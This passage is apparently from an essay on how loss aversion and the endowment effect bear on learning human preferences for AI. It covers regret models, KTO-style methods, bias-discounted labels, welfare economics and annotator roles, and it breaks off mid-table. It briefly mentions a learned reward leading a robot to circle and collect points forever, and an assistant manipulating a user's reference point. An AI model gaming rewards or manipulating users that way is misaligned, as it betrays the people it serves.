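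One paper changes existing methods such as KTO or DPO in two ways. Syncing regularly replaces the old model, which serves as the standard of comparison, with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the standard moves during training. Clipping limits how much more or less likely the new model can make each word or piece of a word, in most experiments to between 0.22 and 4.48 times the old model's probability. The paper also proves that the clipping already used in PPO is a special case of a more general sampling rule derived from the decision weights.

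Training usually works better when a model keeps generating fresh answers for evaluation than when it learns from a collection of stored answers. For Llama 3 8B, fresh answers raised the win rate on everyday requests by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. With syncing and clipping, stored answers did just as well, and one method ran more than six times faster than its fresh-answer version. Stored answers still gave poor results when the original model assigned them very low probability.

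I am less convinced by the psychological explanation. Most of the improvement came from syncing, but the theory of distorted probabilities mainly motivates clipping. Liu and colleagues never measured how people perceive a model's possible answers, because there are far too many. They assumed the distortion has the same shape as it does for money.

The moving reference point resembles the taxi drivers' income targets, which seemed to adjust during a shift, but it is still an earlier copy of the model, and the developer decides when to move it. When the researchers applied the method to mathematics, syncing after every training step made learning collapse, so they synced only every 12 to 24 steps. They chose that schedule to keep training stable, so it isn't evidence of how quickly a person's expectations change.

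### Judging behaviour by regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) takes its reference point from the task. It examines how people compare short clips of behaviour, such as the simulated robot clips that Christiano and colleagues showed to contractors. The standard model assumes that people favour the clip that collects more reward.

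Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching an exit five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. The robot loses two points in each clip, so the standard model predicts that people will be evenly split, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, the value lost by not acting in the best way. When actions have predictable results,

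regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

The best total from the start is −5. After two steps towards the exit, the best remaining total is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, the best remaining total is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With these regrets in place of scores and β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

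When luck is involved, the regret model judges a decision by its expected results, so buying a ticket in a good lottery causes no regret even if the ticket loses, and buying one in a bad lottery causes regret even if it wins. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption about people. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely if they don't know the task well.

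The reference point in the regret model is the best available course of action given the person's goals, and doesn't depend on what she owns. The model therefore predicts that sellers and choosers in the Simon Fraser experiment, who faced the same possible outcomes, would switch from the mug to cash at the same price, but they switched at different prices. The model also has no λ. It uses people's habit of comparing behaviour with the alternatives to infer their goals, but it doesn't explain or correct for the endowment effect.

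### What the regret model can prove

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, an unlimited number of comparisons covering every pair of clips is enough to recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The proof works because a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is the best available, so the clips people rank highest show the best action in every situation.

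The standard model doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose a robot can choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some points and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. People who compare outcomes without making errors will rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whatever the prize is, so their answers can't show whether the robot should gamble. If people judged the decisions instead, they would rank the gamble above the safe action when the prize was 11 and below it when the prize was 9, whether the robot won or lost.

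The standard model also fails when a task can end early. In the exit example, adding two points to the reward for every step would turn the penalty for each step into a gain, so the robot would score highest by never leaving. But two clips of equal length would gain the same number of points, so the model would still predict the same preferences between them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests ways to make annotators follow a chosen model. It also found that adding 50 artificial comparisons designed to fill such gaps made the standard approach produce near-optimal behaviour more often.

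These proofs are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases, because they also rely on the assumption that people judge by regret.

Some human evidence supports the regret model. Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, running into a sheep lost 50, and each step lost more points on brick than on ordinary road. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the standard model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better behaviour in the game.

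This is good evidence that people consider where a clip is heading, but weaker evidence about regret in particular, because the comparison was with a model that ignores the future.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked what happens if people judge by regret but a developer uses the standard model. The learned score then measures how far each action falls short of the best one, instead of the reward it earns. If the developer learned these scores perfectly and treated them as rewards, the best behaviour would be unchanged. With small errors in the scores, a robot might learn to walk in circles, gaining points forever, or to end the task as soon as possible.

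This may help explain why ordinary methods have worked well even though the standard model describes people poorly. It also offers another interpretation of how developers train chatbots, which is often to train each reply separately and ignore its effects on the rest of the conversation. Ignoring those effects makes sense if a reply's score already measures how far it falls short of the best reply, but would be odd if the score were an ordinary reward.

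### Regret in language models

The regret and standard models make the same predictions if actions have predictable results and both clips start at the same point and run to the end of the task. A comparison of two complete answers to the same question nearly meets these conditions. The choice between the models is therefore most likely to matter for long conversations or partly finished work.

Kim and colleagues calculate regret for each step of an answer, using a formula with two parts. The first is the term that DPO uses, the log of the ratio between the ideal model's probability of writing that step and the old model's. The second measures how far the model that wrote the answer departs from the ideal model in the steps that follow. Those later steps matter because a promising half-finished proof is worth more if its writer is likely to finish it correctly. The researchers prove that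 the formula is exact, but in practice they estimate the second part from the single continuation in the data.

They also tested whether the regret method already treats unfinished work as worse. They removed the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) from correct solutions to mathematics problems and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K by about five points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The regret method's score barely changed and was still higher than DPO's, which suggests that it didn't need the extra examples.

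The regret method had mixed results against KTO. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the regret method won 55.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and KTO won 52.3%. But KTO scored higher on Arena-Hard, a test with harder requests (63.9% to 60.1%), and on competition mathematics (67.4 to 65.5). The two methods are based on very different theories of human judgment, but these benchmark scores are too close to show which theory is right.

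The training data can't show that people judge by regret either. For everyday requests, Kim and colleagues used synthetic preference labels, and language models judged the answers. For mathematics, they used correct and incorrect solutions. The direct evidence that people judge by regret still comes mostly from the delivery game.

### Discounting suspect labels

The standard model gives every label the same rationality parameter, β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own β, which is lower if the choice looks biased. A language model first estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

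β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where logistic is the S-shaped curve used in KTO, θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 has a β of about 0.95, and a label with D = 0.8 has a β of about 0.05. When two answers have equal scores, the suspect label has only about a twentieth of the other label's influence on the reward model.

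Suppose three labels favour a biased answer for every one that favours the correct answer. If β is fixed at 1, the biased answer ends up 1.1 points ahead. If β is instead 0.05 for the three biased labels and 0.95 for the correct one, the correct answer ends up about 2.5 points ahead.

Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions designed to reveal biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They then simulated the labels instead of using human annotators, usually with three labels for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer.

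On CogBias, the researchers set k to 30 and θ to 0.4, which makes the formula behave almost like a switch. An untrained model, Mistral 7B, gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. These are the results after training:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

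When there were three biased labels for each correct one, lower fixed values of β and random values did no better than β = 1. On BRU, the adjusted version scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% for the fixed versions. It also scored about eight points higher than the untrained model, but the difference wasn't statistically significant because the test set had only 21 questions. Training on CogBias had little effect on a separate test of truthfulness.

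This shows that the method can undo a large amount of known bias. But when most of the labels are wrong, much of the information about which answer is right must come from the language model that judges them. Adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases in CogBias on which this judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its scores for those.

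They found that a method needs to consider the chosen answer as well as whether the question invites bias. In a test on BRU, a version that considered only the situation scored 9.4%, about the same as ordinary training. Someone who avoids a common mistake gives an especially useful label, so a method that discounts everyone's answers to difficult questions will discard good evidence.

### A selling price has no correct answer

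The main problem with applying this method to the mug is that nobody knows the correct answer. The BRU questions have correct answers, and for CogBias, Horter and colleagues took the correct answer to be the option scored as least biased in the dataset. A judge can learn to recognise the gambler's fallacy because it contradicts the laws of probability, but no such law determines whether a woman should keep her mug or sell it for $5.

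Suppose half the labels come from owners, who always keep the mug, and half come from buyers, who always keep their $5. With a fixed β, the mug and the $5 get equal scores. If the judge treats owners as biased and assigns a D of 0.8 to their choices and 0.2 to the buyers', the $5 scores about 3.7 points higher. If it instead treats buyers as too reluctant to spend and swaps the two values, the mug scores about 3.7 points higher.

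Both results would look clear-cut, but they would come entirely from the judge's opinion. Horter and colleagues could measure their judge's accuracy, which was 98% on BRU and 82% on CogBias, but in the mug case there is nothing to check the judge's answers against.

Even if we agree that the endowment effect is a mistake, a low β has a further problem. It treats a biased choice as nearly random, but the owner's choices aren't random. Suppose only giving up goods feels like a loss to her, and her λ is 2.33. An assistant that knew this could infer from her refusal to sell for $5 that gaining a mug is worth more than about $2.15 to her, whereas one that discounted the label would mostly discard that information. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that modelling a bias often works better than ignoring the behaviour.

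Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for errors about probability but much less persuasive for the endowment effect, because experiments show that selling and buying prices differ without showing which of them, if either, is wrong.

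### Fitting prospect theory to one user

The most direct approach would be to estimate a reference point and a λ for each user. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that prospect theory has had little influence on machine learning, and that most work applying it concerns people's interactions with robots. Liting Sun and colleagues used it in 2019 to model how drivers behave around one another, and Minae Kwon and colleagues used it in 2020 for robots that collaborate with risk-sensitive people.

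Such a model would predict more of the mug owner's choices than a single score can. At prices between $3 and $7, an assistant that ignores ownership can do no better than chance over an equal mix of buying and selling decisions. If it records whether she owns the mug, sets the value of gaining one at $3 and uses a λ of 2.33 for goods, it will predict every choice.

The assistant would have to learn these numbers from her own trades. This would be hard, since Campos-Mercade and colleagues often couldn't determine a person's λ even from 30 decisions.

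Better prediction also doesn't determine how the assistant should use λ. The assistant needs to include her loss aversion to forecast whether she will accept $5 for the mug, but it has to know whether the loss she would feel is a reason to keep it before deciding whether to recommend the offer.

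## Whether reference dependence is a mistake or a value

If the owner's reluctance to accept $5 for her mug is a mistake, the assistant should recommend the offer. If it is a value like any other, the assistant should turn the offer down. The usual argument for correcting her has three premises:

- She has a latent preference, so a single value for the mug lies beneath her two prices.
- Owning the mug changes nothing that matters to that preference.
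- On reflection, she would disown the difference between her prices.

The conclusion is that an AI system learning from her choices should remove the effect of ownership. Whether the premises are true may depend on what a person owns, so this section compares three owners. One woman received a mug a minute ago. A man has lived in his family home for thirty years. The third owner lives beside a factory whose operator wants to buy her legal right to clean air.

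### Whether there is a preference to recover

Economists have proposed several ways to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss one from Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker, who imagined a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about treatments, but his answers contradict one another. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the loss aversion and the distorted probabilities, and picks the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest. An assistant that divided the mug owner's $7 by her λ would be removing loss aversion in the same way.

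Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists explain the shell's lapses of attention and self-control in detail, but not how the inner agent reasons or why its reasoning would produce a consistent ranking. We can't assume that slow, reflective thinking, an obvious candidate for the inner agent, could make all of a person's decisions alone, because it probably evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and partly to support it.

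Their best argument is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he still feels drawn to whichever is displayed more prominently, and taking it is not an error in reasoning. Removing all of Joe's errors might therefore not remove the effect of the display.

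If we insist that a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner has to make up a preference between cake and fruit, and we have no reason to think Joe had that preference all along.

There are good replies to parts of this argument. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a right answer. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one, we can safely call that a mistake. Infante and colleagues had also treated the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a defender of purification, but after he responded, they acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

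*The econ within or the econ above* offers a more ambitious reply, defending purification without an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. We can judge a woman's buying and selling prices for a mug to be inconsistent without assuming that she has a more rational agent inside her.

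This answers the charge of bad psychology, but coherence alone doesn't tell the assistant which value to use. She would be coherent if she valued the mug at $7 in both roles or at $3 in both. Infante and colleagues make this point about the Simon Fraser experiment, where the gap between sellers' and choosers' prices is hard to justify but doesn't show whose price is wrong.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the underlying choice as between two principles. The first is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on context. The second is consumer sovereignty, which is roughly the idea that her own choices determine what is good for her. When her choices change with the context, an economist has to decide which principle to rely on.

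The premise is most plausible for the home, at least as a claim about rankings. A man who has lived somewhere for thirty years has probably thought about whether he wants to leave, and may give the same answer however anyone asks, even if he has no exact price in mind. The mug owner may have only a range of values. The premise is least plausible for the price of clean air, because hardly anyone has bought or sold it.

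Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest description of what the doctor is doing, which they call regularisation. He has to make a decision, so he adjusts the patient's answers until they fit a model he can use, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. Bleichrodt and colleagues admitted that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial. An assistant could regularise her answers about the mug in the same way, but it would then have to defend its choice of model instead of claiming to have found her true value.

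### Whether ownership changes anything that matters

The years of owning the family home clearly matter, because the man raised his children there and knows the neighbours. An identical house across town would not have this history, so losing his home is a different outcome from failing to get that one. His high selling price may then be no more puzzling than a high price for a painting of his grandmother. An assistant that divided that price by an average λ would be discarding some of his ordinary reasons for living there.

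Only part of a home owner's asking price deserves this defence. David Genesove and Christopher Mayer found in 2001 that owners of Boston apartments asked for more when they faced selling for less than they had paid. What someone paid years ago doesn't affect how pleasant an apartment is to live in. An asking price can reflect both a lifetime's attachment to a home and a wish not to sell at a loss.

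The mug has no history that would justify its owner valuing it so highly, so she needs another defence. The simplest is that losing things feels bad. If she sells the mug for $5 and regrets it all afternoon, an assistant that ignored her regret would leave out part of how the sale affected her. Similarly, we don't usually call a dislike of loud noise a mistake just because the noise does no other harm.

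This defence depends on her feeling the loss. Deborah Kermer and colleagues reported in 2006 that people expected losing a gamble to affect them more than winning an equal amount, but that losses affected them less than they had predicted. People seem to underestimate how quickly they will explain a loss away. If that is true of mugs, part of the $7 comes from a bad forecast, and the assistant should give weight only to the loss she will feel. Another part may not be about feelings, since sellers also seem to base their prices partly on what they think a fair market price would be.

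Knetsch, who ran the swap experiment with mugs and chocolate, gave a different reason for taking selling prices seriously. He argued that when people lose something they are entitled to, the right measure of the damage is the compensation they would demand, because the amount they would pay to keep it understates the loss.

People judge taking something away differently from failing to provide it. In a 1986 survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 62% of people called it unfair for a company to cut wages by 7% when there was no inflation, but only 22% called it unfair for a company to raise wages by 5% when inflation was 12%. Workers lose about 7% of their purchasing power in both cases. The survey doesn't settle whether the distinction is sound, because a defender of entitlements will say that the first company took away wages its workers had a claim to, while a critic will say that people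 were fooled by inflation.

The clean-air case makes entitlement harder to dismiss. Horowitz and McConnell found an average WTA/WTP ratio of 10.4 for public and non-market goods. At that ratio, a resident who would pay $100 a year for clean air would demand $1,040 a year to give it up. If the factory could save $500 a year per resident by polluting, it would pollute only if it already had the right to, because $500 is less than she would accept for her clean air but more than she would pay for it.

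Suppose an official decides that loss aversion has inflated the resident's $1,040 and corrects it to $100. Pollution then looks worthwhile, because the factory gains $500 and she loses only $100. But the official has treated her as though she never had the right. Loss aversion also may not explain the whole gap between $1,040 and $100, since standard theory allows a large gap for a good that nothing can replace.

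Entitlement explains less about the mug. It explains why nobody may take the mug without the owner's consent, and so why an assistant should not sell it below her minimum price. It doesn't explain why something she got for nothing a minute ago should be worth more than twice as much to her as it is to a chooser. So it is reasonable to think that owning the mug changes little apart from how she feels about parting with it. That premise is false, or at least badly overstated, for the home and the clean air.

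### Whether people would disown the difference

A natural test is to show people their own inconsistent choices and let them revise them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in the laboratory in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their main results come from 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30.

The participants first decided, for each of a series of rules, whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard principles of rational choice, including transitivity and the principle that someone who picks a lottery from a list of three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. People let these rules determine their choices about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as preferring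 C to A after choosing A over B and B over C. People accepted those only about 10% of the time.

Next, the participants made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Wanting to follow a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. They broke a rule 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

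Finally, the researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their lottery choices. In one example, someone picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a 20% chance of $7 is also on the list, but picks the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery isn't there. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of cases they changed only their choices, to fit the rule, in 13% they only dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict in place.

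This is good evidence that people regard many of their inconsistencies as mistakes, since they revised their choices far more often than they gave up the principle. But they let more than a third of the conflicts stand, even after the researchers explained them. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not conclude that violations of these principles are mistakes in general.

None of their rules was about ownership, and nobody in the experiment had to give up a mug or a home. Their method would still work for mugs. An experimenter could offer people the rule "my price for a mug should be the same whether or not I own it", with an opposite rule as a control, and then show them their buying and selling prices. Many people might well accept the rule for mugs but reject it for their homes.

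Even a woman who accepted the rule would still have to choose a price. She could lower her selling price to $3, raise her buying price to $7, or settle somewhere between them. The statistician Leonard Savage faced a similar problem with two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
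- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2.5 million in the second, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He saw that, under the theory, both choices depended only on whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He decided he wouldn't, so he changed his choice in the second pair and said he had corrected an error.

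Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had simply asked himself a third question and used his answer to overrule one of his earlier answers. He trusted that answer more, but this doesn't show that it was the only correct one. Similarly, the chooser's price is a sensible tie-breaker between the mug owner's $7 and $3 if she accepts it as one, but she doesn't have to.

So even if all its premises are true, the argument for correction shows only that one of her prices is wrong. The assistant would need a further reason to lower the $7 instead of raising the $3.

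### Using only the choices that agree

Some economists try to learn what they can about people's preferences without deciding whether frame effects are mistakes. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed separating the options a person chooses between from the conditions in which she chooses, such as whether she owns one of the options. Roughly, one option counts as better for her only if no admissible set of conditions reverses her choice.

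On this view, $8 is better for the mug owner than the mug, because she would take the $8 whether or not she had the mug. The mug is better for her than $2, because she would choose the mug in either case. Between $3 and $7 her choice depends on ownership, so neither option counts as better. The house may be a clearer case. If its owner would refuse $400,000 for it, and would also pay $400,000 to get it back if he had lost it, then keeping it is better for him than having $400,000. For clean air, neither option counts as better between $100 and $1,040, a range that includes the factory's $500.

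Infante and colleagues call the criterion rather unhelpful in this basic form, but Bernheim and Rangel allow for ruling out some conditions. A choice is suspect if the circumstances impaired a person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what she intended. A developer might reasonably exclude prices from people who had misunderstood the pricing procedure, and this could narrow the range, since training removed the gap for mugs in some experiments. But owning a mug doesn't make anyone inattentive or confused. A developer who excluded the selling price just because the seller owned the mug would assume that ownership shouldn't count, which is the point in dispute.

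In 2020, Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed a way to learn about a population's preferences from the people whose choices don't depend on the frame, without observing anyone twice. In Knetsch's swap experiment, for example, 10% of the class that started with chocolate swapped it for a mug. They chose the mug although their starting point favoured chocolate, so we can infer that they would also have kept a mug if they had started with one. By the same reasoning, the 11% who gave up a mug for chocolate would have chosen chocolate in either class.

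If the two classes were alike, about 21% of students had a preference that didn't depend on what they started with, and 48% of those (10/21) preferred the mug. The other 79% would have kept whichever item they got. In the class that started with nothing, 56% chose the mug, which is fairly close to 48%, although the 48% is based on only about 17 students who swapped.

We can apply the 48% to everyone only if we assume that the students who followed their starting point had the same tastes as those who didn't. Otherwise, the share who prefer the mug could be anywhere from 10% to 89%. The calculation also assumes that nobody favours whichever item they weren't given. That is doubtful, because Campos-Mercade and colleagues classified about a quarter of people as gain-seeking. If many of the students who swapped would have swapped either item, their choices don't reveal a stable preference for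 mugs or for chocolate.

This approach could help a developer with thousands of users, but not an assistant deciding what to do at a price of $5, because at that price the mug owner is one of the people whose choice depends on the frame.

### Working out the answer under both judgments

Another way to avoid a verdict is to calculate what would be best if reference dependence is a mistake, and again if it is a real preference, and see whether the answers agree. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, called this kind of uncertainty normative ambiguity. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, apply the idea to gains and losses. They write a person's welfare as

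welfare = u(x) + y + π × v(x, r)

Here u(x) is the value of a good apart from any reference point, y is the money left for other things, and v(x, r) is the extra pleasure or pain from comparing x with the reference point r. Somebody has to judge whether π is 1, meaning the comparison is a real part of welfare, or 0, meaning it is a bias. People behave as if π were 1 either way, so we can't infer π from their choices.

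For the mug, suppose that gaining one is worth $3 and that the owner feels giving one up as a loss of $7. Selling for $5 makes her $2 better off if π is 0 and $2 worse off if π is 1. Selling for $8 makes her better off under both judgments, and selling for $2 makes her worse off under both. The assistant has to take a side only when the price is between $3 and $7. (This assumes that spending money doesn't feel like a loss. If it does, and gaining the mug is worth $4.58, the judgments disagree only between $4.58 and $7.)

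Reck and Seibold's main example is retirement in Germany. The pension system has a "normal retirement age", which was 65 for the workers they studied, all born in 1946. About thirty times as many people retired in the month they reached it as the pattern at nearby ages would predict. Financial incentives don't explain this, because pensions grew faster for people who worked beyond 65, which gave them a reason to keep working. Reck and Seibold conclude that workers treat the normal age as a reference point and feel any later retirement as a loss of leisure. They estimate that this extra loss is worth about 46% of a worker's wage for the additional time.

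They then simulated two reforms that would each delay the average retirement by four and a half months. One raises the normal retirement age to 66, and the other raises the pension bonus for working past the normal age from 6% to 10.44% a year. The figures include effects on the pension system's finances as well as on workers.

| Reform | Average gain per worker if reference dependence is a bias | Average gain per worker if it is a preference |
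|---|---|---|
| Normal retirement age of 66 | €7,638 | €8,749 |
| Bonus of 10.44% a year | €8,219 | −€523 |

Raising the normal retirement age is an improvement whether workers' aversion to retiring late is a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, they have been retiring too early, and the reform moves them closer to the age that suits them. If it is a preference, the reform helps because someone who retires at 66 no longer feels that he has retired a year late.

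The larger bonus is justified only if workers are biased, because it then corrects a mistake. If they aren't biased, it pays them to do something they have good reason to dislike. The best bonus is 20.4% a year if reference dependence is a bias and 7.8% if it is a preference, so a government would have to decide which it is before setting the rate.

The agreement about the retirement age is less secure than the table suggests, because it comes from a model in which people feel losses only of leisure. Workers may also compare their spending with what they could spend if they retired at the normal age, and a higher normal age would then make early retirees feel poorer. When Reck and Seibold allowed for this, using their preferred estimates, the gain was €7,630 if reference dependence is a bias and only €2,713 if it is a preference. With stronger loss aversion over spending, the reform would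 do harm, and this would happen at a lower level of loss aversion if the feelings count as part of welfare.

Most of the gain may also go to the pension system. In practice, governments that raise the normal retirement age usually cut pensions for people who retire before it. The 2023 working paper estimates that with such a cut, the average worker would lose €2,379 if reference dependence is a bias and €1,268 if it is a preference, while the pension system would gain about €10,000 per worker. The average worker loses in both cases, which helps explain why these reforms are unpopular.

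In the simplest model, lowering a person's reference point never makes her worse off, whether we treat reference dependence as a mistake or a value. Reck and Seibold note that, taken literally, this would mean setting the normal retirement age as high as possible, though workers might not believe a government that called 80 a normal age to retire. Similarly, an assistant could help a user who owns a mug by persuading her to stop thinking of it as hers. Both views would count this as an improvement, but many people would call it manipulation. Agreement between the two views is therefore not enough to justify an assistant's actions.

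### What an annotator's judgment is for

Developers face the same dispute when ownership or wording affects the labels they collect. Whether they should correct the labels depends partly on why they asked people for them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

In the role he calls extension, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases she has no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 work on InstructGPT this way, saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The developer has no reason to defer to an annotator who disagrees with her.

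Annotators can instead provide evidence about facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. A developer who ignored this evidence because she disagreed with it would be making a mistake.

In the remaining role Coyne describes, annotators have authority. They act like a small legislature, and their decision counts because of who they are, even if they have no special knowledge. He thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decision.

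Coyne discusses how the wording of a question affects answers. He doesn't discuss ownership, but his distinctions easily extend to it. Suppose annotators who wrote a paragraph themselves tend to prefer it to an AI's revision, while other readers prefer the revision.

| Why the developer asked | What she should do about the writers' attachment |
|---|---|
| To extend her own judgment | Remove it, unless she shares it |
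| To learn which version has fewer factual errors | Remove it, because it has no bearing on the facts |
| To learn what writers want from an editing tool | Keep it, because it is part of what she is trying to measure |
| To let a representative group decide how the tool behaves | Leave the votes alone, and choose fair conditions before the vote |

The case for correction is strong in the first two rows because the developer can compare the label with her own view or the facts. In the third row, removing the attachment would give her a wrong answer to her own question. She should also record how many writers and how many readers favour each version, because a simple majority would hide the difference between the two groups.

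The last row is more awkward. If the developer adjusts the votes because she thinks the writers are biased, she takes back the authority she gave them. But even when she lets people decide, she still has to choose a frame, because the outcome depends on her earlier decisions about wording and about who sees which version first.

Coyne also warns against describing a system one way and building it another. A company might advertise that its model reflects the public's preferences while quietly discounting every label that its own researchers consider irrational. The public would then seem to share responsibility for decisions that the company had kept for itself. He recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and deciding the annotators' role in each. Developers rarely do this, and annotators given instructions to be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" have to guess whose standard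 to apply.

The mug owner's $7 can have more than one of these roles. When she tells the assistant not to sell the mug for less than $7, she is exercising authority over her own property. Her price doesn't need to be typical, and the assistant doesn't need to believe that the mug is worth $7 to her. If the assistant later uses the same $7 to estimate how much she would enjoy a second mug, it is treating her price as evidence and can reasonably consider how much of that price came from owning the first one.

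## How to ask when answers are unstable

When the mug owner gives different answers to different questions, her assistant has to decide which question to ask. Each way of asking holds some influences fixed and takes others for granted. Economists faced the same problem decades before AI developers did, when courts and regulators wanted prices for things nobody sells.

### Which price to ask for

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the US government to write rules for measuring the damage from oil spills. A fisherman's losses are fairly easy to estimate from his smaller catch. But people may also value a clean bay that they never visit, and nothing they buy reveals how much. Contingent valuation surveys are meant to measure this value by asking people how much money such a place is worth to them.

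The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules, appointed a panel of six to judge whether such surveys could be trusted. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted that willingness to accept (WTA) is the correct measure of damage already done. But nearly all earlier surveys had asked what people would pay to prevent a similar accident, because researchers feared that people would demand unrealistic compensation. The panel called willingness to pay (WTP) the "conservative choice", since WTA should be higher, "if only trivially".

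At Horowitz and McConnell's average ratio of WTA to WTP for public goods, 10.4, a polluter's bill would be about 90% lower if it were based on WTP instead of WTA.

The panel had good reasons to distrust large survey figures. In one study it discussed, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. In another, Norwegians said they would pay more for membership of an environmental organisation than they paid when they had the chance. But both studies asked about WTP. Asking for WTP instead of WTA lowers the figure but doesn't make it match the size of the damage any better. Doshi, in *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, argues that the usual advice to ask for WTP is misplaced in many cases, particularly for environmental damages.

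US agencies also lean towards WTP when they weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. Their guide is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version treats WTP as the default, partly because it is easier to measure, but accepts WTA as valid too. The office issued a new version in November 2023, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). It withdrew that version in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 one (Dudley, 2025, *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*).

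*Contingent Valuation*, a review of the survey method, says that the right price to ask about depends on who holds the property right. Surveys should ask what people would pay for an improvement they have no right to, and what they would accept to give up something they already have a right to. Being easier to measure or more cautious doesn't make a price the right one.

In the mug example, this principle means the assistant should ask for the owner's selling price before it sells her mug, and for her buying price before it buys her one. It never has to convert one price into the other, so it doesn't need to know her loss aversion coefficient, λ.

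The principle assumes that somebody has already settled who owns what. Suppose a shop wants to use the woman's purchase history. If she has a right to keep it private, the assistant should ask how much she would accept to let the shop use it. If the shop is free to use it, the assistant should ask how much she would pay to stop the shop. Two assistants could report very different values for her privacy just because they disagreed about the law.

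### The mug or $5?

A chooser question removes ownership. The assistant asks the woman to imagine that she has neither a mug nor the money, so she gives nothing up whichever she chooses. It then varies the sum to find where she switches from the mug to the cash.

But having neither is also a reference point. The assistant could instead ask her to imagine that she has both a mug and $5 and must hand one back. She would still end up with either a mug or $5, but either choice would now feel like a loss.

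The two questions can give different answers even in a simple model. Let V be the value of gaining a mug, and allow her one λ for mugs and another for money. She should switch at V when choosing what to receive. When choosing what to hand back, she should switch at

V × (λ for mugs) / (λ for money)

As before, her two prices imply that λ is 7/V for mugs and V/3 for money, so this comes to 21/V.

| Value of gaining a mug | Switching point when receiving | Switching point when handing back |
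|---|---|---|
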